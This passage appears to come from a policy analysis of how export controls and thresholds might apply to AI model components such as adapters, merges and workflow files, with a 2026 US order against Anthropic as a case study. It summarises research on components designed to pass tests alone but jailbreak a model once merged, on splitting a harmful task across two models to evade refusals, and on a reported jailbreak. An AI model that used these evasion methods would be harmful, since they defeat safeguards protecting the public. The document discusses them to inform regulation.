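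Merging seldom creates much skill by itself, however. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merged up to twelve public specialist models for each of four base models. The simplest method could produce a model better than all its parents, but generally by less than 1% averaged over 16 tests. The tests covered general ability, not dangerous skills. The results suggest that the exception matters mainly when one component already has the dangerous skill, in which case an inspector could look for that skill in the components.

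### Models built to fail together

In most of the cases so far, testing each component on its intended base would have revealed the problem. However, components can be deliberately designed to pass such tests. Li and colleagues built pairs whose components mostly passed alone but gave harmful answers to 72–85% of requests once merged. This laboratory result shows that such components are possible, but it doesn't measure how common they are on hosting sites.

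### Models that work together without merging

Harm can also arise when one model passes work to another without merging their weights, as in Jones and colleagues' 2024 experiment with insecure software. In the final version of their paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, they report the same pattern with explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets. The combined models sometimes succeeded ten times as often as either model alone.

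Llama 2 70B needed Claude 3 Opus to do the harmless part of the software task. When Jones and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B both parts, it succeeded in only 3.3% of attempts, so splitting the task does not by itself explain the pair's success. The benefit of combining models also depended on the weaker model's ability, since Opus with the smaller Llama 2 13B succeeded in only 4% of attempts. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers expected the problem to grow as both the weaker and stronger models improved.

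A rule about merging would not cover this misuse, because nobody combines any weights. Anthropic has never published the weights of Claude 3 Opus, the stronger model, so nobody outside the company could have merged it with Llama. The user sends Opus an ordinary request, copies the answer, and gives it to the weaker model with a different request. Anthropic sees only a customer asking for secure software, and if the weaker model runs on the user's own computer, nobody else sees the second request. Better refusal training in Opus would not help either, because it never received a request it should have refused.

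## Catch-all export controls: licences triggered by end use

A catch-all control is an export rule that requires a licence for an unlisted item because of its intended use or user. Most export rules work from lists. A government lists the technical specifications of an item, such as a pump made of a certain alloy that moves more than a certain volume per hour, and anyone who exports a matching pump needs a licence. Under the list alone, a slightly smaller pump needs no licence, even if the buyer will install it in a weapons plant. Testing AI components one at a time has the same weakness, because a file that passes can go to anyone for any purpose.

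### Why governments added rules about use

During the 1980s Iraq bought equipment for its chemical, nuclear and missile programmes from Western companies, much of it not on the control lists of the time. German firms, for example, supplied equipment for what Iraq described as a pesticide works at Samarra, where it made mustard gas and nerve agents. Listing every vessel, valve and pump that could be used this way would have imposed licensing on much of the ordinary chemical industry, and a determined buyer could still have ordered a model just below the limits.

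In December 1990, four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, US President George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. It extended licence requirements to any item, listed or not, that an exporter knew was going to a chemical weapons, biological weapons or missile programme. In 1994, the European Union included a similar clause in its first common rules on exporting dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

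The US rules also let officials tell a single exporter that specified items going to specified users need a licence. This clause has changed little in decades, and the Bureau of Export Administration already had the power before it became the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in 2002.

### From an ordinary order to a licence decision

The US catch-alls are in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls* that unlisted items of US origin remain subject to the rules on end use and end users. If a US company receives an order for vacuum pumps that are not on the control list, it still has to consider who will use them and for what.

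The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024), the March 2024 edition of the rules, lists the forbidden nuclear uses. These uses, whether direct or indirect, include any work on a nuclear explosive device or its components, reactors outside international inspection, and plants that separate isotopes or reprocess spent fuel.

If the company knows when it ships the pumps that they will serve one of these uses, it needs a licence, even if BIS has not told it so. Legally, "know" covers more than certainty. BIS can also require a licence by giving the company an "is informed" notice, on the ground that there is an "unacceptable risk" of the pumps reaching such a use. BIS does not have to show that the company suspected anything, and an official can give the notice orally if a written version follows within two working days. If the pumps are already in transit, the company must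 stop the shipment until it has a licence.

Officials then decide whether to grant the licence. For nuclear uses, they consider whether the pumps suit the stated purpose, whether that purpose suits the buyer, and whether the buyer has a record of illegal purchases. For missiles, they refuse if the export would make a "material contribution" to a missile programme. Under the missile rule, an exporter who knows that an item will go into a rocket or drone in certain countries, but cannot find out the weapon's range, still needs a licence.

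Under Article 4 of EU Regulation 2021/821, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item once the national authority has told it that the item is or may be intended for one of three uses: chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them; military use in a country under an arms embargo; or parts for illegally exported military goods. An exporter who discovers such a purpose independently must report it, and the authority decides whether to require a licence. In the United States, the exporter's knowledge alone triggers the requirement. A small supplier needs less legal judgment under the EU rule, but the rule still depends on the supplier discovering the use and reporting it.

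Article 5 applies the same procedure to unlisted products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through their data and communications. The forbidden uses are internal repression and serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. This is as close as either system comes to protecting private individuals. It shows that lawmakers can extend a catch-all to purposes other than weapons, though it would not cover sexual deepfakes, because an image adapter is not a surveillance product.

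The US government doesn't publish its "is informed" notices, so outsiders can't count them. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department has used them "fairly regularly" for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before announcing a broader public restriction. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) cites notices to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025.

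The effect of catch-alls is even harder to measure, because a company that turns down a suspicious order may leave no record, whereas governments record the licences they refuse. Cremean considers how readily foreign developers can make the same AI software and how far a US rule could limit its spread, and argues that many controls on such software would be ineffective. This is a reason to expect little from controls on widely available components, but it does not measure what catch-alls have achieved.

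### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government has used an "is informed" notice against AI models once. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, at 5.21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account, Anthropic needed a licence to export either model to any destination or to give any foreign person access, wherever that person was. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

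The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) that it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whose access the order did not restrict.

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, 15 CFR 744.22, is an export regulation concerning military intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security had revised Part 744 in January 2021 to carry out the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in which Congress called for controls on support for foreign military intelligence services. The second, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), is part of that Act and allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this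 second power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

In the letter, Lutnick justified the order by citing a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, but he did not give the evidence. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the order to be about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that every other model it tried, including some much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration.

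Anthropic had an interest in that comparison, but it still affects whether the order was justified. If other available models gave the same help, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep that help from a foreign intelligence service. The government may have been worried about abilities that the reported technique did not reveal. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed such assessments to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department.

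The order was also much wider than the military-intelligence rule it relied on. The Bureau of Industry and Security's section 744.22 covers military intelligence bodies of ten countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, while the order covered every foreign person worldwide. The practical argument for this breadth is that an intelligence officer can open an account through a third country, and a company that cannot verify a user's nationality cannot verify their employer either. But the same argument would justify a worldwide order against almost any online service that a foreign army might find useful.

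Kessler confirmed that the notice did not need approval from the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review ordinary licence applications. Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already questioned the procedure in a letter of 18 June, which Representative Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026). They asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the public notice process in the 2018 Act, what evidence supported the finding of military-intelligence risk, and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities.

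The department withdrew the order in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupted harmless programming work more often.

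Through the notice, the government obtained a technical change and a set of promises in under three weeks, without writing a regulation or going to court. But the notice also interrupted use of the model for everyone, based on evidence that users could not examine.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a company with employees in Canada who had lost access to Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. It argued, among other things, that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers, because a person who uses a model over the internet does not receive the model.

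When a user queries Anthropic's model, it runs on Anthropic's computers and the weights stay there. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies had relied on for the view that remote use of software is not an export if no software or technology is transferred. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

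Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether answering a question could be such a release and finds this a considerable stretch. BIS has explained that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

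The government could reply that a user can train a rival model on the answers to enough questions, a practice called distillation, and so obtain much of the model without seeing its weights. The object-code rule is a good answer to this, because that rule also does not take account of the possibility of laborious reconstruction. The government has a more promising argument that an answer containing information necessary to make a controlled item may itself be controlled technology, which the user certainly receives. An article on model outputs in Just Security calls this a largely neglected problem. But Lutnick's order restricted two whole models and named no controlled item that their answers would help anyone make.

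The challengers had the stronger argument under the existing rules. That argument would not help someone who distributes components, however, because anyone who downloads an adapter receives the complete file.

### A catch-all for model components

A catch-all written for components, in plain words, might read as follows.

> Anyone supplying a component needs a licence if they know that the recipient will use it, alone or with other components, to make non-consensual intimate imagery or to obtain a language model's help with a weapon of mass destruction. The licensing agency may also inform a supplier that a named component, recipient or kind of supply needs a licence because the risk of such use is unacceptable.

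The words "alone or with other components" make this rule useful against combination harms. A regulator would not have to test every possible pair of adapters, because the rule depends on what the recipient plans to make. The rule would not restrict the same adapter when a fan uses it for a film poster. The table applies the first sentence of the rule to five cases.

| Supply | Who knows of the harmful use | Result |
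|---|---|---|
| A maker sells a likeness adapter to a buyer who wants sexual images of a colleague | The maker and the buyer | The maker must apply, and the agency refuses |
| A stranger downloads a likeness adapter from a hosting site to make such images | The stranger | No supplier has to apply |
| An image service runs a likeness adapter with an adult base model for a customer | The customer, and perhaps the service | The service must apply if it knows |
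| Someone publishes a mathematics adapter that weakens a model's refusals | Nobody | No one has to apply |
| An attacker publishes two adapters that become harmful when merged | The attacker | The rule does not apply unless the attacker knows that a recipient plans one of the listed uses |

The anonymous download is the most common of these cases and the hardest for the rule to cover. The adapter's maker, the hosting site's operators and the base model's developer don't know what the downloader will combine the file with. Only the downloader knows the purpose, and the rule does not require recipients to apply for a licence. Requiring them to apply would not help much, since few people would ask permission to make an illegal image.

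In ordinary trade, an exporter can ask the buyer for a name, an address and a statement of use before shipping. A model-hosting site could ask for the same details, but checking them would take a great deal of work. The celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai were together downloaded roughly 19,000 times a day on average. If officials spent ten minutes on each download, these models alone would require about 400 of them working full time, and they would be unable to verify most of the statements they read.

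The National Security Policy Center (2025) calls it "near impossible" to demonstrate knowledge of end use through digital code or changes to model weights. This is right for a file considered in isolation, but suppliers often have other evidence of end use. Some likeness adapters had openly sexual names or descriptions, and a buyer who commissions one may explain its purpose. A catch-all control could reach those suppliers, although it would miss most anonymous downloads.

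Enforcement would still be difficult. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that national authorities see far less of a digital transfer than of a physical shipment, and may need audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. Some companies and researchers don't realise they are exporters. Hobbyists who publish adapters are even less likely to have a lawyer or compliance office.

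The second sentence of the draft avoids the problem of knowledge. An official could inform a hosting site that a particular adapter now needs a licence, and the site would have to stop supplying it until it obtained one. A site that could not identify its users would probably withdraw the file from everyone, like Anthropic in June, so the licence requirement would work as a removal order. The site could instead start identifying its users. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute so that it could collect data on citizenship and nationality.

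A notice about one file also has limited effect, because people can re-upload their copies elsewhere, as they did after Civitai's ban. Officials could write a broader notice covering every likeness adapter, but that would restrict a whole class of files, most of which are not openly sexual.

Notices would work better if sent to a service that runs models on its own machines. Its operators can see which adapters a customer loads together, as Alibaba could from its records, so an official could require a licence for a combination while leaving each component available separately. The service could comply by blocking that combination.

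### Why published components fall outside the rules

The draft covers openly shared files, but existing US export law mostly does not. Under 15 CFR 734.7 (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*, as of August 2026), unclassified software and technology are outside the regulations once someone has made them available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. Posting a file on a public website is one of the listed ways to do this. The exclusion covers both software and technology, so it matters little which of the two a file of weights is.

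The catch-alls in Part 744 apply only to items that are subject to the regulations, and published software isn't. Suppose a foreign intelligence officer writes to thank a hobbyist for an adapter and says that a military unit will download the next version. If the hobbyist posts that version publicly, the rule on supplying items to military intelligence ordinarily does not apply, however clear the warning was. A separate rule in Part 744 restricts what US persons may do to support certain weapons and intelligence activities, and it might apply if the hobbyist gave the unit further help.

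A developer also seems not to need a licence for the upload that first makes a new base model public. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) states, in official answers to researchers' questions, that the rules do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question".

The regime still covers some components. An adapter that a maker sends privately to one customer abroad is not published, and neither is a merged model that a company keeps for its own offices. A developer who gives weights only to approved applicants, and forbids them to pass the weights on, has also restricted dissemination. The exclusion can therefore burden careful publishers, because a developer who screens recipients may need licences for the foreign ones but would need none to post the same file for everyone.

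The Harvard Law Review suggests that this exclusion also gave Anthropic a plausible way to avoid the June order. That seems doubtful, because the public could buy the model's answers but could not get a copy of the model to pass on.

The US government briefly adopted a control on model weights in January 2025, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a broad exclusion in that rule for models whose weights were publicly available. An article in Just Security argues against controls on open models because they would force developers to verify users' identities and end open access, yet have little effect on domestic misuse. This last point is especially strong for sexual deepfakes, because a US citizen who downloads an adapter from a US site to make images of a neighbour has not exported anything.

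Lawmakers can narrow the exclusion. Section 734.7 keeps electronic files for making a firearm, or its frame or receiver, under control even after someone has posted them online, if the files are ready for a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to use. A similar exception for AI might cover a model that is ready to make sexual images of a particular person. It would cover a merge of a likeness adapter and an adult base model, but not the two separate files, because neither is ready to make such images alone. To control a component, lawmakers would have to single it out in advance, as they did with the frame and the receiver.

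European law also exempts software and technology in the public domain, but the exemption is in the notes to the control list. Those notes state what the list does not control, whereas Article 4 applies to items that are not on the list. It is therefore less clear that publication protects an exporter who knows that a file is going to a weapons programme. This uncertainty does not affect likeness adapters, because Article 4 does not cover deepfakes.

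### Where a control could still take hold

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if applied only at the right chokepoints, meaning stages of supply where a control can still stop something. For components, looking for these stages is a better approach than looking for a licence applicant behind every download. It can succeed only if such a stage exists for the harm in question and the law covers it.

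For a large base model, the obvious time to send a notice is before publication, when officials can identify the developer and the developer holds the only copies. But if the regulations don't cover publishing a file, a notice at that stage would have a weak legal basis, and the government would probably need an exception like the one for firearm files. It would also have to judge the model before anyone had made the adapters that will later be added to it.

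Controls could also apply to services that run models for their customers. These services have accounts and payment records, and they can refuse a request even after years of allowing similar ones. The government would face Legion's objection that using a model is not the same as receiving it. A domestic law on harmful services could avoid this objection because it would not depend on the service being an export.

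Likeness adapters are harder to stop at the source because people can make them at home, so there is no small group of manufacturers to notify. A control could still apply when a maker sells an adapter, or when a service combines one with a model that generates nudity. It could not easily reach someone who trains and uses an adapter at home.

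## Component thresholds: size, value, concentration and kits

A component threshold is a rule that applies only when a part exceeds a set share, size, concentration or amount of computing. Suppliers can usually tell from the item itself whether it exceeds the threshold, without knowing who will use it or why. This would be useful on a hosting site, where people who upload adapters rarely know anything about the people who download them. But governments wrote the existing thresholds for machines, chemicals and very large AI models, and the components used to make sexual deepfakes are tiny by nearly every measure those thresholds use.

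### A share of the product's value

US export law follows American parts into products made abroad. If it did so without limit, one controlled American chip could bring a Dutch factory machine under US rules wherever it went. The de minimis rule exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled US content. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, in the text of April 2026, sets out the calculation:

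share = (value of controlled US content ÷ value of the finished product) × 100

A product is exempt from the regulations if controlled American parts make up 25% or less of its value, or 10% or less if it is going to one of a few embargoed countries. Suppose a Dutch company sells a measuring machine for $200,000, and the controlled American parts inside it are worth $30,000. Those parts make up 15% of the machine's value, so it is exempt if it goes to most countries but not if it goes to Iran.

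Exporters count an American part towards the American share only if it would need a licence to go to the same country by itself. They ignore the catch-all controls when deciding this, so a part that would need a licence only because of its intended use does not count. The parts that matter most in combination harms are ordinary until someone puts them to a particular use, so the rule leaves them out.

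Most model components are free, which creates a further problem for a rule based on value. If every file in a merge costs nothing, each file's share of the value is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. When prices are missing, BIS lets exporters use comparable market prices or the costs of production and distribution. The first version of Stable Diffusion took 150,000 hours on data-centre graphics processors, according to its model card, while a likeness adapter takes 15 minutes, according to online guides. If an hour costs the same in both cases, the adapter accounts for about one part in 600,000 of the total cost. A value test would therefore always single out the base model, even though the adapter supplies the face.

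BIS sets no minimum American share for some items. Foreign encryption technology that incorporates certain American encryption technology stays under US rules however small the American share. So do some chipmaking machines bound for China, if they contain even one American chip of a listed type. These exceptions reflect the fact that a part can matter far more than its price suggests. Lawmakers could also set no minimum for likeness adapters, but the rule would then work as a list of controlled components, and it would cover even an adapter that a fan uses to make film posters.

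### Parts made for a controlled item

Many entries on the US control list cover parts that are "specially designed" for a listed item, such as a military aircraft. Section 772.1 of the regulations defines the phrase in two steps, which BIS calls "catch" and "release":

specially designed = caught by paragraph (a) and not released by paragraph (b)

Paragraph (a) covers an item whose properties are peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance. It also covers any part, accessory or software for use in or with a listed item. BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* explain that the properties test mainly decides the status of finished products and materials. BIS's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool* directs most parts to the broader use test.

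Paragraph (b) then releases parts that are too ordinary to control. Some are simple hardware, such as the nut plates cited in BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. Others have an equivalent in an uncontrolled product already in production, or were developed for both controlled and uncontrolled products. For example, a bracket made solely for a listed fighter aircraft remains controlled, but paragraph (b) releases it if the manufacturer already fits an equivalent bracket to an ordinary airliner.

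Suppose lawmakers listed models made to produce sexual images of identifiable people. An adapter that reproduces an actor's likeness works with such a model, so paragraph (a) would cover it. But fans use the same adapter with base models that draw clothed people, so paragraph (b) would probably exempt it. Most ordinary-looking components also have lawful uses, so they would be exempt too.

An adapter built solely for a listed model would remain controlled. So would the paired language-model components that Li and colleagues designed to fail together, if the list covered the merged result. The test is therefore better suited to deliberate sabotage than to the usual sexual deepfake. An exporter who relies on the developer's purpose also needs documents from the time of development, which someone who trains an adapter at home in 15 minutes is unlikely to have.

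### The concentration of a mixture

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires member states to declare certain industrial chemicals that people can also use to make weapons. Many paints, inks and cleaning products contain small amounts of them, so the member states agreed on concentration limits:

concentration = (weight of the listed chemical ÷ weight of the mixture) × 100

For most of the dual-use chemicals that the Convention lists, companies need not declare mixtures containing 30% or less of the chemical. The limit is 1% for three substances that are more dangerous, or up to 10% if the year's total stays below a set weight. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate their chemical and biological export controls, also uses a 30% limit for most ingredients of chemical weapons. A tonne of ink containing 200 kilograms of a listed solvent is 20% solvent, so it falls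 below that limit.

The Convention treats weak mixtures leniently because recovering the chemical from them may be difficult and the total weight may be too small to matter. Neither reason applies to model weights. An adapter can be misused without extracting it from a merged model, because the merged model already has the adapter's capabilities. A chemist can also measure how much solvent is in the ink, but the weights of a finished merge do not show which components went into it.

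Ma and colleagues' weaker merges with an uncensored model showed that dilution has some effect on refusals, but a 30% threshold could still be badly wrong. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, Gemma lost most of its protection against hateful language when the pretrained model had a weight of just 10%, and a 30% threshold would have exempted that mixture.

### Computing thresholds for AI models

In January 2025 BIS added an entry for model weights to the US control list. The entry, 4E091, covers models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, according to the National Law Review. An operation is one step of arithmetic, and 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains how to count them for a simple network:

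operations = 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. By this formula, a model with 500 billion weights reaches the threshold after training on about 33 trillion tokens.

The entry does not cover published weights. It also exempts models derived from published ones, unless the extra training exceeds 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of a total defined in the notes, whichever is higher. Another exemption covers any closed model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best published model, so it grows as open models improve. Together these exemptions exclude practically everything on a site like Civitai.

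BIS anticipated one way of combining models. Suppose a company trains an unpublished model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and uses its answers as training data for a second model, which takes 3 × 10²⁵. Neither figure reaches the threshold, but if more than a tenth of the second model's training uses those answers, the company must add the two figures, plus the operations used to generate the answers. The second model's total is then at least 1.1 × 10²⁶, and it needs a licence if its weights remain closed. The notes do not mention merging, although a similar addition rule would be easy to write for it.

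BIS has never enforced the entry. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the whole rule, and the law firm Akin reports that Jeffrey Kessler told officials not to enforce it. But Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) notes that BIS had still not formally removed the rule, so the text remains in the Code of Federal Regulations. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, accepted the Commerce Department's position that the planned rescission was not yet final.

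The European Union uses computing to decide when someone who modifies a model takes on duties of their own. Under its AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) extend this role to some people who modify a model. The news site PYMNTS quotes the test as a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission presumes such a change when

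computing used for the modification ÷ computing used for the original > 1/3

According to the law firm Freshfields, if the modifier cannot find or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model that poses systemic risk. Very few modifications come near these amounts. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the one-third limit as a way to spare most people who adapt models. Even those who cross it have to document only their own changes and new training data.

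The Commission's test concerns how a modification changes a model, but its formula measures the compute used to make the modification. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes the assessment as case by case, with the one-third line as a presumption. This leaves some room to argue that a small adapter has significantly changed what a model can do. But the FAQ ties the provider role to the one-third line, so a regulator who made that argument would depart from the Commission's explanation. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

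Several small modifications may also add up without making anyone a provider, because the formula, as the FAQ states it, applies to one modification at a time. If four developers in turn each add training equal to 10% of the original, the final model has had 40% more training, but each developer stays well below the one-third threshold. A merge may not count at all, because averaging weights involves no training.

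Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated. In April 2026, Luca Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold for the most capable models, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The Commission has had the power to impose fines since August 2026 (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026), so an outdated threshold now has financial consequences for companies whose models cross it.

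### How small the harmful part can be

The table compares three small components with the models they modify. The adapter in the first row has rank 16, which means that the shorter side of each of its two grids of numbers is 16 cells long. Each grid holds 16 × 4,096 numbers, so the two together hold 131,072.

| Measure | Small component | Base model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in one table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights | 131,072 (rank-16 adapter) | 16,777,216 | 0.78% |
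| Numbers in the part of Stable Diffusion that draws | 768 (embedding) | About 860 million | 0.00009% |
| Hours of training | 0.25 (likeness adapter) | 150,000 | 0.00017% |

The embedding is about a millionth the size of the model. In training time, the EU threshold works out to a third of 150,000 hours, or 50,000 hours, which is 200,000 times what a likeness adapter takes. This comparison treats an hour on a home graphics card as equal to an hour on a data-centre processor, but home cards are generally slower, so the true gap is probably wider.

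The fallback limit leads to a similar result. A card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second completes 9 × 10¹⁶ in 15 minutes, and the limit, a third of 10²³, is about 370,000 times that. The base model may not qualify as a general-purpose model either. If the processors that trained Stable Diffusion averaged a plausible 10¹⁴ operations a second, training took about 5.4 × 10²² operations, which is below the 10²³ that the Commission uses as a guide.

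Training every likeness adapter on Civitai would probably take less time in total than the amount that would make one modifier a provider. Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 celebrity models there. At 15 minutes each, these would take about 8,600 hours to train, or 17% of the threshold.

Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because a likeness adapter is no larger than a harmless one. A file that teaches a model to imitate watercolours can have the same rank, cost and training time as one that teaches it a classmate's face. In Wagner and Cetinić's count, about 15% of the adapters on Civitai depicted a real person, so a threshold low enough to catch those would also catch more than five other adapters for each one. People could also get below a file-size limit by splitting an adapter, since two rank-8 adapters can add up to exactly the same change as one of rank 16.

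Thresholds work when danger grows with quantity. Twice as much of a weapons ingredient makes roughly twice as much of the weapon, so a small amount in a barrel of ink matters little. Training compute is a rougher guide to danger, but models trained with much more of it tend to have more capabilities, and few developers can afford 10²⁶ operations. Training compute is therefore a reasonable basis for choosing which base models to examine.

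For likeness, size is a poor guide to harm. A base model that can draw nude bodies lacks only the person's face, and 768 numbers may be enough to supply something close to it. Above the minimum needed for a recognisable likeness, extra size adds little to the harm. A threshold based on effect, such as the rise in a model's rate of harmful answers after someone adds an adapter, would avoid this problem. But measuring the effect requires testing the combination, and thresholds are attractive mainly because they make such tests unnecessary.

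### Gun kits at the Supreme Court

The law on kits instead treats a set of parts as the finished product if the set is nearly complete and its purpose is clear. The leading recent example is the Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), on guns that people assemble at home.

The US Gun Control Act of 1968 requires firearms dealers to hold a licence, check buyers' backgrounds and keep records, and it requires manufacturers to mark each gun with a serial number. Some companies took the view that a kit of parts is not a firearm, and sold kits without doing any of this. Police sent about 1,600 of the resulting untraceable guns to the federal government for tracing in 2017, and over 19,000 in 2021. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) responded in 2022 with a rule that extended the Act to kits that a buyer can readily complete.

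The Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two. Under the Act, a firearm must be a weapon, and it must be able to fire, be designed to fire, or be able to "readily" be converted to fire. Justice Gorsuch applied this definition to a kit called "Buy Build Shoot", which contained every part of a pistol. In an ATF test, a person who had never seen the kit built a working gun in 21 minutes with common tools and online videos.

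Gorsuch reasoned that people often use a word such as "table" or "weapon" for an unfinished object when its function is obvious, as with a flat-pack table that still needs hours of assembly. The Act also lists starter guns, which fire blanks, as weapons, although converting one to fire bullets can take almost an hour. If a starter gun is readily convertible, a kit that takes 21 minutes to assemble must be too.

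ATF decides whether a kit is readily convertible by considering the time, ease, expertise and equipment needed to complete it, and whether the other necessary parts are available. The Court did not say how incomplete a kit must be to fall outside the Act. Gorsuch compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap. The challengers had argued that the Act could never cover a kit, so the Court needed only one clear example of a covered kit to reject their argument. ATF accepted that it could not regulate separate triggers, barrels, stocks or magazines under this part of the Act.

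The challengers' best argument was that Congress had mentioned sets of parts in other definitions. It defined a destructive device to include "any combination of parts" from which someone could readily assemble one, and a silencer to include certain single parts. The Court replied that the narrower wording for weapons did not exclude every kit. Lawmakers writing a rule for AI components could avoid this dispute by expressly mentioning combinations.

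### Bundles and workflow files

Model components also come in sets. A publisher can put a base model and several adapters in one download. More often, people share a workflow file, a small text file that lists the base model and adapters an image program should load, the strength of each adapter, and the steps to run. ComfyUI, a popular program for image models, can rebuild the whole set-up from this file once the user has the listed components. Programs for merging language models use similar files that list the models and their proportions.

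A kit rule suits the clearest of these cases. Suppose someone publishes a download containing an adapter for an actor's likeness and a pornographic base model, under a name advertising nude pictures of the actor. The set is complete, its purpose is obvious, and a beginner can use it within minutes. The publisher should not escape responsibility just because each file passes inspection on its own. The rule applies whatever the adapter's size, so it avoids the main weakness of the other thresholds.

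The word "readily" would exclude much less for AI components than it does for guns. Some gun kits take many hours and special tools to assemble, so courts can distinguish a nearly finished weapon from a pile of metal. Loading a likeness adapter into a compatible base model takes seconds, and free base models are always available. Under ATF's factors, almost any likeness adapter on its own could count as a nearly complete kit. A kit rule for AI would therefore have to depend on whether someone supplied the components as a set and what the set was for.

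A kit could be defined the way BIS's de minimis rule defines "bundled" software. Under that rule, software is bundled with a product if the two travel together and the software "is configured for the item", even if it is not physically part of the product. A workflow file that sets an actor's adapter to 80% strength on a named pornographic model would meet the configuration test. A page that only lists a compatible base model should not, because every adapter needs a base model and ordinary technical information would then become evidence of a kit.

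Purpose is harder to establish when the name is neutral. A workflow for film posters might combine the same actor's adapter with a popular base model that can also generate nudity, and these components could be identical to those in an abusive set. The written request stored in the file, the sample images and the publisher's description may show the difference, but the publisher can remove or change them all. A rule that applied regardless of purpose would therefore cover the poster workflow, but requiring clear evidence of purpose would exempt abusive publishers who chose their words carefully.

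The kit approach can also cover abuse that involves no likeness adapter. A workflow for undressing people in photographs needs only an editing model and a picture that the user supplies. The picture is missing from the set, but the user already has it, and ATF's factors include the availability of missing parts. A rule that covered incomplete sets could therefore apply to this workflow.

Recipes that contain no components raise a separate problem. A seller of gun kits delivers the parts, whereas the author of a workflow file may publish only the names of files that other people host. The gun case raised no question of free speech, but a US law against publishing such a list probably would. A narrower law could cover only people who supply the components along with the recipe, but then a publisher could avoid it by linking to the files instead of including them.

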